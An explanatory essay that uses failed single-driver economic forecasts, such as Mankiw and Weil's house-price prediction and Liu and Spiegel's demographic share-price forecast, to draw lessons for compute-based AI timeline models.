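# What failed single-driver macro forecasts teach about AI timeline models

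## What a single-driver forecast is and how it is tested

A single-driver forecast predicts one quantity, such as the price of houses, from the expected path of one other quantity, such as the number of adults in the population. Economists have made such forecasts for house prices, share prices, inflation and output, often ten or twenty years ahead. In recent years, AI researchers have built similar models that estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, mainly from the growth of the computing power used to train them. The economic forecasts interest people who work with these models because many are old enough to check against what happened, while most of the AI forecasts are not.

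### Three parts

The *driver* is the one input whose future path the forecaster relies on. The *link* is the relation, estimated from past data or simply assumed, that turns the driver into the quantity of interest. The remaining part is an assumption about everything else that affects the outcome, usually that it will stay constant or follow a smooth trend. In the simplest case:

outcome = link × driver + everything else

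An invented town has 50,000 adults, and its average house costs $220,000. A forecaster estimates from past records that each additional thousand adults adds $4,000 to the average price. The adult population accounts for 50 × $4,000 = $200,000 of today's price, and everything else, such as interest rates, building costs and wages, accounts for the other $20,000. The town has had few births lately, so in twenty years it will have only 40,000 adults. If everything else stays at $20,000, the forecast is 40 × $4,000 + $20,000 = $180,000, a fall of 18%.

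The forecast can miss badly even if the population projection is exactly right. The true link may be 1 rather than 4, with everything else contributing $170,000. That split matches today's price equally well (1 × 50 + 170 = 220), but it implies a price of $210,000 in twenty years. If the link is right but mortgage rates fall, raising the contribution of everything else from $20,000 to $80,000, the price rises to $240,000. If mortgage rates instead rise and eliminate the $20,000, the price drops to $160,000, further than the forecaster expected.

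Published forecasts can be divided into the same parts. In *Boomer Retirement*, Liu and Spiegel (2011) asked how the ageing of the American baby boom generation would affect share prices. Their driver was the number of people aged 40 to 49 relative to the number aged 60 to 69, which they took from Census Bureau projections. For the link, they fitted the relation between that ratio and the price-earnings ratio of large American companies over 1954 to 2010, and found that age structure explained about 61% of the movement in the price-earnings ratio. To turn price-earnings ratios into share prices, they also needed future earnings, which they assumed would grow at a steady 3.42% a year in real terms, the average for the same period. They forecast weak share prices for more than a decade. They wrote that they had examined "a single factor", and they named others, such as foreign demand for American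 shares, that might change the forecast.

### Why careful people make such forecasts

Much of the appeal of a single-driver forecast is that the driver can be easier to predict than the outcome. For example, everyone who will be 60 in twenty years is 40 today. Deaths and migration make the future size of that group somewhat uncertain, but far less uncertain than interest rates in twenty years.

Mankiw and Weil (1989), whose paper *The Baby Boom, the Baby Bust, and the Housing Market* made a well-known forecast of falling house prices, checked whether their driver, housing demand calculated from the ages of the population, could itself be predicted. They showed that the Census Bureau had repeatedly misjudged future births, and wrote that any housing forecast that depended closely on births would be suspect. Then they used a sample of about 53,500 households from the 1970 census to estimate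 how much a person of each age adds to a household's demand for housing. People under 20 added very little, and demand rose sharply between 20 and 30, so an error in the birth forecast takes about twenty years to reach the housing market. When they reconstructed the demand forecasts that older birth projections would have produced, all of them tracked demand growth well for about two decades. This showed that the driver was predictable, but it did not test the link from demand to prices.

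The other attraction of a single-driver forecast is that a plausible mechanism can support it. Mankiw and Weil expected the number of young adults to affect house prices because young adults set up households and need somewhere to live. *The Past, Present, and Future of Macroeconomic Forecasting* (Diebold, 1997) separates structural forecasting, which interprets data through a particular economic theory, from nonstructural forecasting, which exploits correlations in past data with little theory behind them. Someone who searched hundreds of data series and found that house prices had once moved with rainfall would have no reason to expect the correlation to last. We can learn more about AI from failed forecasts that had a real mechanism, because there is also a plausible account of why more computing power should produce more capable systems.

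However, a mechanism usually establishes only the direction of an effect, and its size has to be estimated from data. Mankiw and Weil used data on tens of thousands of households to estimate how age affects housing demand. To estimate how demand affects prices, they used correlations over time in national data, and they called that part of their analysis "relatively atheoretical". A single forecast can therefore include both a structural step and one that is close to curve-fitting.

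Theory does not guarantee accuracy either. Diebold recounts that large multi-equation forecasting models built on Keynesian theory had their heyday in the late 1950s and 1960s, but that studies in the early 1970s found that simple statistical extrapolations with no economic theory often forecast just as well. He also describes Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism that people's rules for making economic decisions generally change when government policy changes, so a relation estimated under one policy may not hold under the next. Economists call a lasting change in a fitted relation a structural break.

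### How to tell whether a forecast is any good

In-sample data are the observations a forecaster used to build a model, and out-of-sample data are observations the forecaster did not use. Because the forecaster chooses the link to make in-sample errors small, a good fit to the past is partly a result of that choice. A textbook section, *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, warns that errors on the fitted data are not a reliable guide to the size of true forecast errors, and that a method's accuracy can be determined only on new data. Forecasters commonly set aside about a fifth of the data, fit the model to the rest, and test it on the part they set aside.

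Choices made before any fitting can also make a model look better than it is. Liu and Spiegel compared the middle-aged with the old, whereas an earlier group of economists had compared the middle-aged with young adults. Their reasons were sensible (young adults own few shares), but they made the choice with all the data from 1954 to 2010 available. Holding back some of the data does not fully solve this problem, because the forecaster may already know roughly what those years look like. The cleanest test is to make a dated forecast and wait for the outcome, but a twenty-year forecast takes twenty years to produce a single result.

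Even then, the size of the error means little without a naive benchmark for comparison. A naive benchmark is a forecast that needs no theory, such as "no change" or the historical average. Suppose the average house in the invented town costs $215,000 after twenty years. The demographic forecaster correctly predicted a fall, but the forecast of $180,000 was less accurate than assuming no change. It was off by $35,000, while a no-change forecast would have been off by $5,000.

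The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Methodology* treats "no change from the current value" as the most naive baseline. It limits each benchmark to information that existed when the original forecast was made, which keeps hindsight out of the comparison. Naive forecasts are harder to beat than they look, which *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) attributes partly to their robustness. In *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal and Welch (2004) examined variables that researchers had used to predict how much shares would return above safe assets, and found that none would have helped a real investor do better than the historical average.

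A forecast of "no change" is too easy to beat when a quantity grows every year, as AI capability does. *Some simple forecasting methods*, from the same textbook, describes the drift method, which continues the average change of the past. For AI, a fair test is usually whether a model based on computing power predicts better than a straight line through recent progress.

### From computing power to a date

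An AI timeline model is a quantitative model that gives dates, or probabilities of dates, for milestones in AI capability. The usual driver is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Researchers compare numbers this large in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

Training compute alone would understate progress, because methods improve as well. Algorithmic progress is the improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a given capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a later OpenAI model that does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, although both took the same amount of training compute. Despite its name, algorithmic progress also includes better training data.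 Effective compute accounts for both sources of growth by multiplying training compute by the gain from algorithmic progress. If a company trains with four times as much compute as last year, and its methods are three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown twelvefold.

Epoch AI's 2023 *Direct Approach interactive model* shows how a single-driver forecast produces a date. It projects its driver, effective compute, from trends in investment, hardware and algorithms. Its link is a compute requirement, an estimate of how much effective compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy as the industrial revolution did. The model dates the milestone to the first year in which effective compute exceeds that requirement. It handles everything else by assuming that the trends continue, up to limits the modellers set, and that the current approach to AI remains dominant.

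The economic forecasts ask how high something will be on a given date, and the AI models ask on what date something will be high enough. The arithmetic is short:

years to go = orders of magnitude still needed ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

Suppose a milestone needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. The forecast is then four years. If the milestone needs ten million times today's level instead, the forecast is seven years. If the original requirement is right but effective compute grows tenfold only every two years, the forecast is eight years. The requirement is the link between the driver and the milestone, and the growth rate describes the driver. The formula leaves out everything else, on the assumption that neither number will change.

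Newer models replace the single threshold with a gradual relation but have recognisably the same parts. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa links effective compute to the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The share rises along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, fastest around 50%, then slowly again towards 100%. Under the range of steepness Kwa assumes, going from 50% to 73% automation takes between about 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. He also states his assumption about everything else. He expects any reasonable model to put superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

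In one respect the AI models start from a weaker position than the demographic ones. A census can count today's 40-year-olds, but effective compute is partly an estimate even for the present. Ho found published estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess was tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. The two ingredients of effective compute, physical compute and algorithmic progress, may not be separable either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes of method whose benefit grows with the amount of compute. If that is right, much of what looked like steady invention was a by-product of larger training runs, and it would slow if the runs stopped growing. As Ho points out, the finding relies on a long extrapolation from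 small experiments, so it is only suggestive. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, went further in its mid-2026 update and called the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught".

### Two suspected faults

The links in single-driver forecasts may rest on too few observations. Liu and Spiegel had 57 years of data, but the baby boom passed through the American age structure only once, and neighbouring years resemble each other. The number of independent observations behind their link (the effective sample size) was therefore much smaller than 57. The shortage is even clearer with AI, because the milestones lie ahead and nobody has a past case to fit. Kwa describes the assumptions behind his parameters as "basically educated guesses", and thinks the model probably can't be tested on data from before 2026,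 because AI automated so little AI research before 2025.

The other suspicion concerns omitted forces, meaning anything outside the model that moves the outcome. These can speed things up or slow them down, so knowing that a model leaves something out is not enough to determine which way to move the date. People who distrust a dramatic forecast tend to look for forces that would slow things down or soften the blow, which for AI might include a shortage of training data or government intervention. Within the AI Futures Project, one forecaster guessed that modelling data shortages would push the dates back a little, while another had come to expect more capital spending on AI than the model's inputs reflected, which would bring them forward. The best-known miss so far is an influential 2020 forecast centred on the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, it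 now looks about twenty years too late, chiefly because its estimate of algorithmic progress, which came mainly from a study with six data points, was far too low.

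## Two demographic forecasts followed to their end dates

American births rose from 2.86 million in 1945 to 4.30 million in 1957, then fell to 3.14 million by 1973. Once those children were born, anyone could estimate when they would want houses, when they would buy shares for retirement and when they might start selling them. Mankiw and Weil used the population's age distribution to forecast house prices from 1987 to 2007, and Liu and Spiegel used it to forecast how highly investors would value shares up to 2025. Both end dates have passed, so we can compare the forecasts with what happened.

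### How the house price forecast worked

Mankiw and Weil started from their census estimates of how much a person of each age adds to the value of a household's home. (For renters, they took the value to be 100 times the monthly rent.) A ten-year-old contributed about $200, a 20-year-old about $3,700, a 30-year-old about $8,400 and a 65-year-old about $8,000. For each calendar year, they then multiplied the number of people of each age by that age's contribution and added up the results:

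housing demand in a year = sum over all ages of (contribution at that age × number of people of that age)

This index changes only with the size and ages of the population. It grew 1.66% a year in the 1970s, when the baby boomers were setting up home. Mankiw and Weil projected that growth would slow to 0.68% a year in the 1990s and 0.57% in the 2000s.

Mankiw and Weil kept the contributions at their 1970 levels throughout. In the census data, contributions declined by about 1% for each year of age after 40, and they thought this was probably because older people in 1970 belonged to poorer generations. If so, baby boomers would want more housing at 60 than the 60-year-olds of 1970 did, but the index is calculated as if they would want the same amount.

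Mankiw and Weil estimated the link from demand to prices by running regressions on annual data from 1947 to 1987. In the fullest version, which controlled for a time trend, national output and interest rates, a 1% rise in housing demand went with a 5.3% rise in the real (inflation-adjusted) price of housing. The t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) was above 9, and researchers commonly treat anything above 2 as unlikely to be chance. Oddly, they found no clear relation between housing demand and the quantity of housing, which they attributed to noisy construction data.

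The famous forecast came from a simpler version with only the demand index and a time trend. The forecast was that real house prices would fall by 47% by 2007 if the historical relation continued. Mankiw and Weil warned that demand was about to grow more slowly than at any time in their sample, and that they could not be sure what effect this would have. But they thought that even half the predicted fall would probably be "one of the major economic events of the next two decades".

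### Where the fall came from

The same paper contains an even simpler equation, which makes the arithmetic easy to follow:

change in log price = −0.06 + 4.7 × change in log demand

Changes in logarithms add up from year to year, and small ones are close to percentage changes. So in this equation real prices fall by about 6% a year if housing demand doesn't grow, and each 1% of growth in demand adds 4.7 percentage points to the yearly price change. Demand has to grow by about 1.3% a year to keep real prices level.

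The demand index rises from 1,399,964 in 1987 to 1,613,635 in 2007, an increase of 15%, or 0.142 in logs. Multiplying by 4.7 gives +0.67. Over 20 years the constant contributes 20 × −0.06 = −1.20. The total is −0.53, which converts to a fall of about 41%. (The version behind the published forecast has a slope of 4.65 and a trend of −0.065, and the same steps give 47%.)

Demand grows in every year of the forecast, and by itself it would have nearly doubled house prices. The unexplained constant produces the whole fall. Applying the equation to the previous twenty years shows what the slowdown in demand does:

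| | 1967–1987 | 1987–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the demand index | 36% | 15% |
| Contribution of demand (logs) | +1.45 | +0.67 |
| Contribution of the constant (logs) | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Implied change in real price | +29% | −41% |

The constant applied throughout, so the slowdown in demand turns the rise in prices into a fall. That makes the constant more important, because it determines how much demand must grow to keep prices from falling. Mankiw and Weil gave no reason why real house prices should drop 6% a year when demand is flat. The number looks like a by-product of the steep slope. Demand had grown by about 1.4% a year since 1947, which at a slope of 4.7 would have pushed prices up by 6.5% a year. Prices had risen by only about half a percent a year, so fitting the equation to the data required a large negative constant to make up the difference.

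The constant was also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.02. If we hold the slope at 4.7, a constant of −0.04 gives a fall of 12%, and a constant of −0.08 gives a fall of 61%. This somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because refitting the line with a different constant would also change the slope. If the slope adjusts so that the line still passes through the average of the past data, the range narrows to a fall of between 29% and 52%. Neither range includes a rise or allows for a change in the relation itself.

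In a 1991 comment on the paper, the economist Bruce Hamilton criticized the trend of −8.1% a year in the fullest version of the regression. At that rate, houses would lose four-fifths of their real value in twenty years if demand, output and interest rates did not change.

### Should a predictable fall already be in the price?

Hamilton also objected that today's demand for housing should determine today's rent, whereas the price of a house depends on the rents it will earn for decades. This leads to the standard objection to forecasting asset prices from a predictable driver. If everyone can see that buyers will be scarce in twenty years, people should pay less for houses now, and the expected fall should happen early and gradually. A forecast of a large fall spread over two decades assumes that buyers will keep ignoring public information.

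Mankiw and Weil had examined this problem themselves by simulating a baby boom in a theoretical model of the housing market. In the simulation, growth in the number of adults doubles from 1% to 2% a year for a decade, with ten years' notice. If buyers look ahead, prices rise by about 7% in all, mostly before the extra adults arrive. Prices rise by about 14%, during the boom, if buyers naively expect them to stay where they are. Applying the slope of 4.7 to the same number of extra adults implies that prices would end up almost 60% higher than without the boom.

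So the regression gave an effect at least four times as large as either version of the theory predicted. Mankiw and Weil had also assumed that supply and demand respond weakly to price, in order to get large price changes, and more conventional values shrank the predicted effects further. They concluded that buyers were closer to naive than to far-sighted. In their data, changes in the demand index accounted for 30% of the variation in annual house price changes, even though anyone could have known the index about twenty years ahead. That is decent evidence against perfect foresight, but it does not explain why the measured effect was so much larger than the naive model allows, and a coincidence between one baby boom and one housing boom would produce the same correlation.

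They also argued that homeowners could not easily profit from knowing the future, because selling meant paying tax on gains and losing the tax advantages of ownership. This answer is reasonable for houses but much less so for shares, which investors can sell in seconds. The objection mostly does not apply to AI capability, because a model's ability this year does not rise when people expect more computing power in 2030, although investment might.

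### The critics

Hendershott (1991), in *Are Real House Prices Likely to Decline by 47 Percent?*, reported that the equation fitted only the 1950s and 1960s well. Its cumulative forecast for 1970 to 1987 was off by a factor of four. Those years were part of the data used to estimate the equation, so anyone could have found this in-sample failure before publication. A t-statistic of 9 for a whole period can hide the fact that a relation has stopped holding in the more recent half.

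Another criticism concerned how builders respond to prices. Woodward (1991), in *Economists' prejudices*, argued that housing supply is fairly elastic in the long run. If prices drop well below the cost of building, construction slows until the shortage supports prices again. Krainer (2005), in *Housing Markets and Demographics*, noted that Mankiw and Weil had assumed a 1% increase in supply for every 1% increase in price, while other researchers had estimated 1.5% to 3%.

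Krainer described an unusually weak response from builders when prices shot up in the late 1990s, and pointed to research attributing this to land-use regulation and physical geography, especially in places where productivity was growing fast. The critics had expected flexible supply to limit a fall in prices, but it mattered more that inflexible supply amplified a rise, which hardly anybody in the original argument had worried about.

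### What house prices did

Krainer put the increase in real house prices at 3.5% a year between 1987 and 2004, against a forecast fall of 3% a year. His figure compounds to a rise of about 79%, which is probably too high. *The Baby Boom*, a 2005 Federal Reserve Board paper by Martin, includes data showing that real prices doubled from 1963 to 2005. If prices rose 79% after 1987, they rose only about 12% in the previous 24 years, yet Mankiw and Weil reported increases of 19% to 32% in the 1970s alone.

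*A Nation of Gamblers* (Glaeser, 2013) reports that real house prices in 20 large American cities rose by 76% between January 2000 and March 2006. They then fell by 36% by May 2009, and at the time of Glaeser's lecture they were only 7% above their January 2000 level. The forecast ended in 2007, shortly after the peak.

The forecast was for prices far below those of 1987, but the crash took them back only to around the level of 2000, so it was not the predicted fall arriving late. Solman (2012), in *Mistakes*, a column for the American broadcaster PBS, stated that real prices had risen by more than half even after the crash. He named no index, and his figure is hard to reconcile with Glaeser's, since it would require a rise of about 40% before 2000, in a period that included several years of falling prices. When Solman asked Mankiw whether he wished to correct the forecast, Mankiw replied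 that he and Weil "have not revisited that paper", although the two had published a reply to their critics in 1991.

Real prices were well above their 1987 level in 2007, so a naive forecast of no change was closer than Mankiw and Weil's. Hendershott found the fault in their model, but his own forecast was also worse than the naive one. He thought real prices were more likely to fall than rise over the following two decades, and gave a fall of 10% to 15% as the most likely outcome. His error was much smaller than theirs, but he also got the direction wrong.

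### A repair that fitted better

Martin defended the demographic explanation in 2005. He accepted that Mankiw and Weil's prediction of a large permanent fall in house prices was "obviously wrong", but argued that they had left out interest rates, which the baby boom also affected.

Martin values a house at the rents it will earn, discounted at the interest rate. A house that rents for $10,000 a year forever is worth $200,000 when the interest rate is 5% and $250,000 when it is 4%. If the rent drops to $9,000 while the rate falls from 5% to 4%, the price still rises, to $225,000. In Martin's model, an economy with an unusually large share of working-age people produces a lot, and people want to save some of it for the leaner years after the boomers retire. They cannot store goods or build more houses in the model, so they bid for existing assets. Interest rates fall and house prices rise,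 even though everyone knows prices will fall later.

When Martin switched off the interest-rate channel and used the ages of peak housing demand, his model came close to the old forecast, with prices peaking in the late 1980s and falling about 25% over the next 15 years. With the channel on, the model followed the rise in American prices up to 2005 and reproduced most of the turning points.

Much of that fit was built in. Martin chose parameters that made the model pass through the actual prices of 1963, 1994 and 2005, and among the candidates he kept the one that came closest to the peaks of 1979 and 1989. He also applied the same parameters to other countries, which was a harder test. With Japanese population data, the model put a house price peak in 1992, two years after the real one, followed by a fall of 30% over fifteen years, compared with an actual fall of about 34%. This is impressive,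 but Martin already knew what had happened in Japan, and any researcher whose model had failed there might have changed it.

Martin's forecasts of the future were a fairer test, with mixed results. He expected American house prices to peak between 2005 and 2010. On Glaeser's figures they peaked in March 2006, although many people were already talking about a bubble when Martin wrote. He then expected prices to fall by more than 30% over fifty years. They fell further than that in about three years, and by 2022 they had passed their 2006 peak even after adjusting for inflation. Prices peaked when he expected but then followed a completely different path, which suggests that something other than the slow retirement of the boomers was at work.

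Martin did better on interest rates. His model had long-term real rates falling until around 2020 and then rising as the baby boom generation died off. *U.S. Equities December 2025* (Silverblatt, 2025) lists year-end yields on ten-year American government bonds of 2.41% in 2017, a low of 0.92% in 2020, and 4.17% in 2025. The turn came about when Martin predicted, although these yields include expected inflation, which real rates exclude, and the pandemic and the inflation after it strongly affected the timing.

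Ireland was the worst miss. Martin's model matched Irish house prices exactly from 2002 to 2005. Because Ireland had a young population, he forecast that prices would double again by 2010, a prediction he called "remarkable". They peaked in 2007 and then collapsed.

Martin's repair correctly identified an omitted force but still did not produce a reliable forecast. It added a second way for population to affect prices, but population remained the only driver. The model left out lending standards, which loosened and then tightened sharply in both countries.

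### Share prices, 2010 to 2025

Liu and Spiegel, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, found a correlation that looked strong on a chart. Between 1981 and 2000, the ratio of people in their forties to people in their sixties rose from about 1.2 to 2.1, while the price-earnings ratio of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, tripled from about 8 to 24. Both ratios declined in the 2000s.

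They first used the projected age ratio to calculate a "potential" price-earnings ratio for each future year. They then estimated how fast the actual price-earnings ratio returns to its potential, and found that it closes about 43% of any gap within a year. Together, these estimates implied that the price-earnings ratio would fall from about 15 in 2010 to about 8.3 in 2025, then recover slightly to 9 by 2030. Under this forecast, real share prices would be 13% lower in 2021 than in 2010 and would not return to their 2010 level until 2027.

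Liu and Spiegel acknowledged an objection to their forecast in their own article, which was that rational investors should anticipate predictable demographic changes, so current prices should already reflect them. They published the forecast anyway, but cautioned that theory left the matter far from certain.

By the end of 2013 the S&P 500 had gained 47% and the price-earnings ratio had risen slightly, to nearly 17. Liu, Spiegel and Wang (2014), in *Global Aging*, reran the model with the three new years of data, and it now forecast a ratio of 8.23 for 2025. Three more observations could do little to change a relation estimated from nearly sixty, so the model still projected about the same ratio, but from a higher starting point, which implied a steeper fall.

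The 2014 article also included a test that should have caused more concern than it did. If people buy shares in middle age and sell them in old age, the pattern should appear in other rich countries with ageing populations. Liu and colleagues tested the other six G7 countries, and none showed the positive and statistically significant relation they had found in the United States. The correlations were weak for France and the United Kingdom, and negative for Germany, Italy and Japan. Outside the G7, South Korea's correlation was also negative, while China's was positive but about half the size of the American one and based on only 24 years of data.

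They concluded that ageing abroad was unlikely to add to the pressure on American shares, and they kept the American forecast. But a mechanism that operates in only one of seven similar economies needs explaining. Differences in pension systems and attitudes to shares might account for it, though the more obvious reading is that the American correlation was an accident of timing.

Liu and Spiegel revisited the question on 5 March 2018, in the San Francisco Fed's *Is Boomer Retirement Still Weighing Down U.S. Equity Markets?* They took the relation they had estimated up to 2010 and applied it to the actual age ratios for later years. It gave 13.0 for 2011, close to the actual 13.4, but 9.1 for the end of 2016, when the actual figure was 20.6. They had earlier estimated that a gap between predicted and actual figures would shrink by 43% a year, but it grew from 3% to 126% in five years. They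 acknowledged that the original relation "could be spurious" and repeated the argument, also made by the economist James Poterba, that prices should already reflect predictable demographics. They added that a correction might still come, though its timing and size were highly uncertain.

This check used actual population figures, so we know that population changed as expected and that the forecast failed because the assumed link between population and the outcome did not hold.

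At the end of 2025, the date of the forecast low, the S&P 500 stood at 26 times estimated earnings for the year, according to Silverblatt, an analyst at the company that runs the index. His figure uses operating earnings, which leave out some one-off costs. FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026) gave a ratio of 22.1 in January 2026, using the earnings analysts expected over the following twelve months. By these measures, the actual ratio was between two and a half and just over three times the forecast of 8.3. Liu and Spiegel missed Silverblatt's figure by almost 18 points, while a naive forecast that the ratio would stay at 15 would have missed it by 11.

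The forecast for share prices did even worse. The S&P 500 rose from about 1,258 at the end of 2010 to 6,845.50 at the end of 2025. Consumer prices rose by roughly half in that time, so shares more than tripled in real terms over a period when Liu and Spiegel had expected them to lose value.

The rise of a few giant technology companies seems to be only part of what the forecast left out. Seven of them made up 34.9% of the index's market value at the end of 2025. But in Silverblatt's figures for the index's eleven sectors, even the cheapest, energy, traded at 16.7 times earnings, twice the level that the age ratio implied for the whole market.

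### The popular version

Harry Dent, an American investment author, reached a much larger audience with forecasts based on the same driver. He shifted the curve of past births forward by 45 to 50 years, the age at which people spend the most, and used the result to forecast the economy and the stock market. In *The Great Boom Ahead* (1993), he predicted a long boom that would end in the late 2000s. The economy did boom in the 1990s, and a severe recession began at the end of 2007.

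His other forecasts went badly. In *The Next Great Bubble Boom* (2004), he expected the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, to reach about 40,000 by the end of the decade. It peaked just above 14,000 in 2007 and did not close above 40,000 until May 2024. *The Great Crash Ahead* (2011) predicted a collapse. By Silverblatt's figures, the Dow rose from about 12,200 at the end of 2011 to about 17,400 at the end of 2015, and it finished 2025 at 48,063.

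Dent's hits deserve some credit, since few people in 1993 were naming a date for the end of a boom that had barely started. But the 2007 recession began with mortgage lending, and his theory concerned spending by people in their late forties. When a forecaster makes many predictions and the theory's mechanism does not match the event, it is hard to tell whether a correct prediction was just lucky.

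### What these cases cannot show

We chose these forecasts because they are well known, and they are well known largely because they were dramatic and wrong. Hendershott was already calling the 47% figure "infamous" in 1991. A local official who uses birth records to estimate how many school places a town will need in five years is also making a single-driver demographic forecast, but few people would write about it if it turned out about right. We therefore cannot infer from famous failures how often such forecasts fail, or whether they fail more often than forecasts with many inputs.

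The cases are also not independent. Mankiw and Weil, Martin, Liu and Spiegel, and Dent all relied on the American baby boom, so these cases are to a large extent attempts to learn from the same event.

A failed forecast also doesn't prove that the driver had no effect. Krainer suggested in 2005 that the demographic decline in house prices might already have happened but been hidden by a surge in demand from other causes. Prices might have risen even more if another baby boom had added to demand. We can't test this, because we can't observe what American house prices would have done in the 1990s with more young adults.

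## Forecasts from government spending, money, oil geology and the yield curve

Four other well-known forecasts relied on drivers unrelated to the baby boom, and some worked for years before they failed. They concern American unemployment after the Second World War, inflation since the 1980s, American oil production, and the recession that many economists expected in 2023.

### Unemployment after the Second World War

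At the height of World War II, the US government bought almost half of everything the economy produced. In 1945, economists in Washington tried to predict what would happen to jobs when most of that spending stopped. *Forecasting Gross National Product and Employment during the Transition Period* (Hagen and Kirkpatrick, 1947) describes the method behind two projections made just after Japan surrendered.

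The method divides spending into two parts. Hagen and his colleagues estimated government purchases, business investment, rent and purchases of durable goods such as cars one by one. They assumed that the rest, mainly food, clothing and services, would follow income roughly as it had from 1929 to 1940. For the first quarter of 1946, the separate estimates and the constants in the fitted relations came to $114.2 billion at an annual rate. Consumers would spend a further 29.4 cents for each dollar of total output:

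total output = 114.2 + 0.294 × total output

Solving this gives 114.2 ÷ 0.706 = $161.8 billion. Each dollar of lost government spending removes about $1.42 of output, because people who lose income also spend less. Government spending was due to fall by about $50 billion from its level in early 1945, and nothing else in the projection rose by nearly as much. Hagen and his colleagues then converted output into jobs, subtracted those jobs and the armed forces from the expected labour force, and got 8.1 million unemployed. By mid-1947, unemployment fell to 5.6 million in the more favourable projection and rose to 9.3 million in the other.

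Sapir (1949), in *Review of Economic Forecasts for the Transition Period*, compared the projections with what happened. He had helped produce a similar set.

| First quarter of 1946 | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Government spending | $49.0 billion | $39.6 billion |
| Private investment | $13.3 billion | $23.1 billion |
| Consumer spending | $99.5 billion | $121.0 billion |
| Total output | $161.8 billion | $183.7 billion |
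| Unemployed | 8.1 million | 2.7 million |

Inflation explains some of the gap in output, since the forecasters assumed stable prices. With Sapir's rough correction for prices, output fell about 15% from the first half of 1945, compared with a forecast of 22%. So the forecasters were right to expect a steep drop in output, but badly wrong about jobs. In early 1945, 0.8 million people were unemployed, so a forecast of no change would have missed by 1.9 million, while Hagen's missed by 5.4 million.

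Government spending fell even further than Hagen had expected, but a better projection of it would have made his forecast less accurate. If we put the true figure into his equation and change nothing else, forecast output drops to about $148 billion and the unemployment forecast gets worse.

Klein (1946), in *A Post-Mortem on Transition Predictions of National Product*, blamed the forecast error on the assumed relation between income and consumer spending. In passages quoted by Cochrane (2012), an economist critical of Keynesian models, Klein wrote that the error was large enough to produce "disastrous policy recommendations". The forecast implied that the government should stimulate an economy that was already short of goods.

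During the war, people who could not buy cars or refrigerators mostly saved the money. The forecasters assumed they would keep doing so while durable goods remained scarce, but people spent heavily on food, clothing and other things they could get. Sapir calculated that a single relation between total consumer spending and income would have removed about 60% of the error in output for the last quarter of 1945, but less than 40% for the next quarter. Taxes and benefits mattered more by then, because Congress had left people with more money to spend than the forecasters assumed.

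The unemployment forecast was also fragile because it was a small remainder after subtracting large numbers. The forecasters expected a labour force of 62.8 million, but the actual figure was 59.2 million. Hagen and Kirkpatrick admitted they had overlooked that discharged servicemen might rest before looking for work, which temporarily kept 1.5 to 2 million people out of the labour force. They still thought their method was sound.

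The main force the forecasts omitted was private demand, which the war had helped to create. Fujita, Ramey and Roded (*Why Didn't the U.S. Unemployment Rate Rise at the End of WWII?*, 2024) argue that military spending had crowded out houses, cars, appliances and business equipment for years. When the war ended, the economy had a shortage of these goods and the spare capacity to make them. They show that a simple economic model can produce the boom from this shortage alone, without wartime savings or low interest rates.

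The public's cash and bank deposits rose from $151.1 billion in November 1945 to $161.6 billion in December 1946, according to an article from FEE, a free-market educational foundation. These figures count against the more familiar explanation of the spending boom, that households spent their wartime savings. But those savings could have supported the boom without shrinking if people with money in the bank felt able to save less of their current income, as Sapir suspected they did.

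Some forecasters got the transition right. Cafe Hayek's *Post-war "austerity"* (2012) quotes a 1947 reply to Klein by the economist W. S. Woytinsky, who knew of about thirty forecasts and said roughly half had pointed towards inflation. Nearly all the others came from followers of Keynes. Woytinsky was not a neutral judge, since he had made one of the correct forecasts, but Sapir agreed that the model-builders had done worst. Sapir also noted that older economists tended to do better because they relied more on the history of earlier wars. Klein's unpublished 1945 forecast came much closer using a statistical model, so such models were not bound to fail here.

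### Money growth and inflation

Monetarists are economists who regard growth in the stock of money as the main cause of inflation. They start from an accounting identity, in which velocity is the number of times a year that the average dollar pays for newly produced goods and services:

money × velocity = prices × real output

For small changes, this means inflation is roughly money growth plus velocity growth minus output growth. Suppose money grows by 10% and output by 4%. If velocity rises by 3%, inflation is 9%. If velocity falls by 3%, inflation is 3%. The identity always holds, so the accuracy of a forecast from money growth depends on how well the forecaster can predict velocity.

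Milton Friedman, the best-known monetarist, had a good record going into the 1980s. *Milton Friedman and U.S. Monetary History* (Nelson, 2007) recounts that in 1981 he expected inflation to fall to 6%, and in 1982 it did. He was then using M2, a broad measure of money that includes savings deposits, and had written that new kinds of accounts made narrower measures misleading. In early 1982 he switched to one of those measures, M1, which consists mainly of cash and checking accounts.

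M1 then grew at double-digit rates, and Friedman predicted that inflation would rise again. He forecast 8% for 1983, but it was about 4%. In April 1984 he expected consumer prices to be rising by 8% to 10% in 1985, but inflation stayed below 5% in every month from 1983 to 1986. Because M1 growth had slowed sharply, he also forecast a recession for the first half of 1984, but the economy grew exceptionally fast in the first quarter. Friedman said afterwards that he had "no easy explanation of what went wrong."

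According to Nelson, Friedman was wrong because he misjudged velocity. The velocity of M1 had been rising by about 3% a year before 1981. Friedman expected that to slow to perhaps 1.5% if prices became stable, but the upward trend disappeared. Interest rates fell after 1982, so people gave up less interest by keeping money in checking accounts and kept more of it there.

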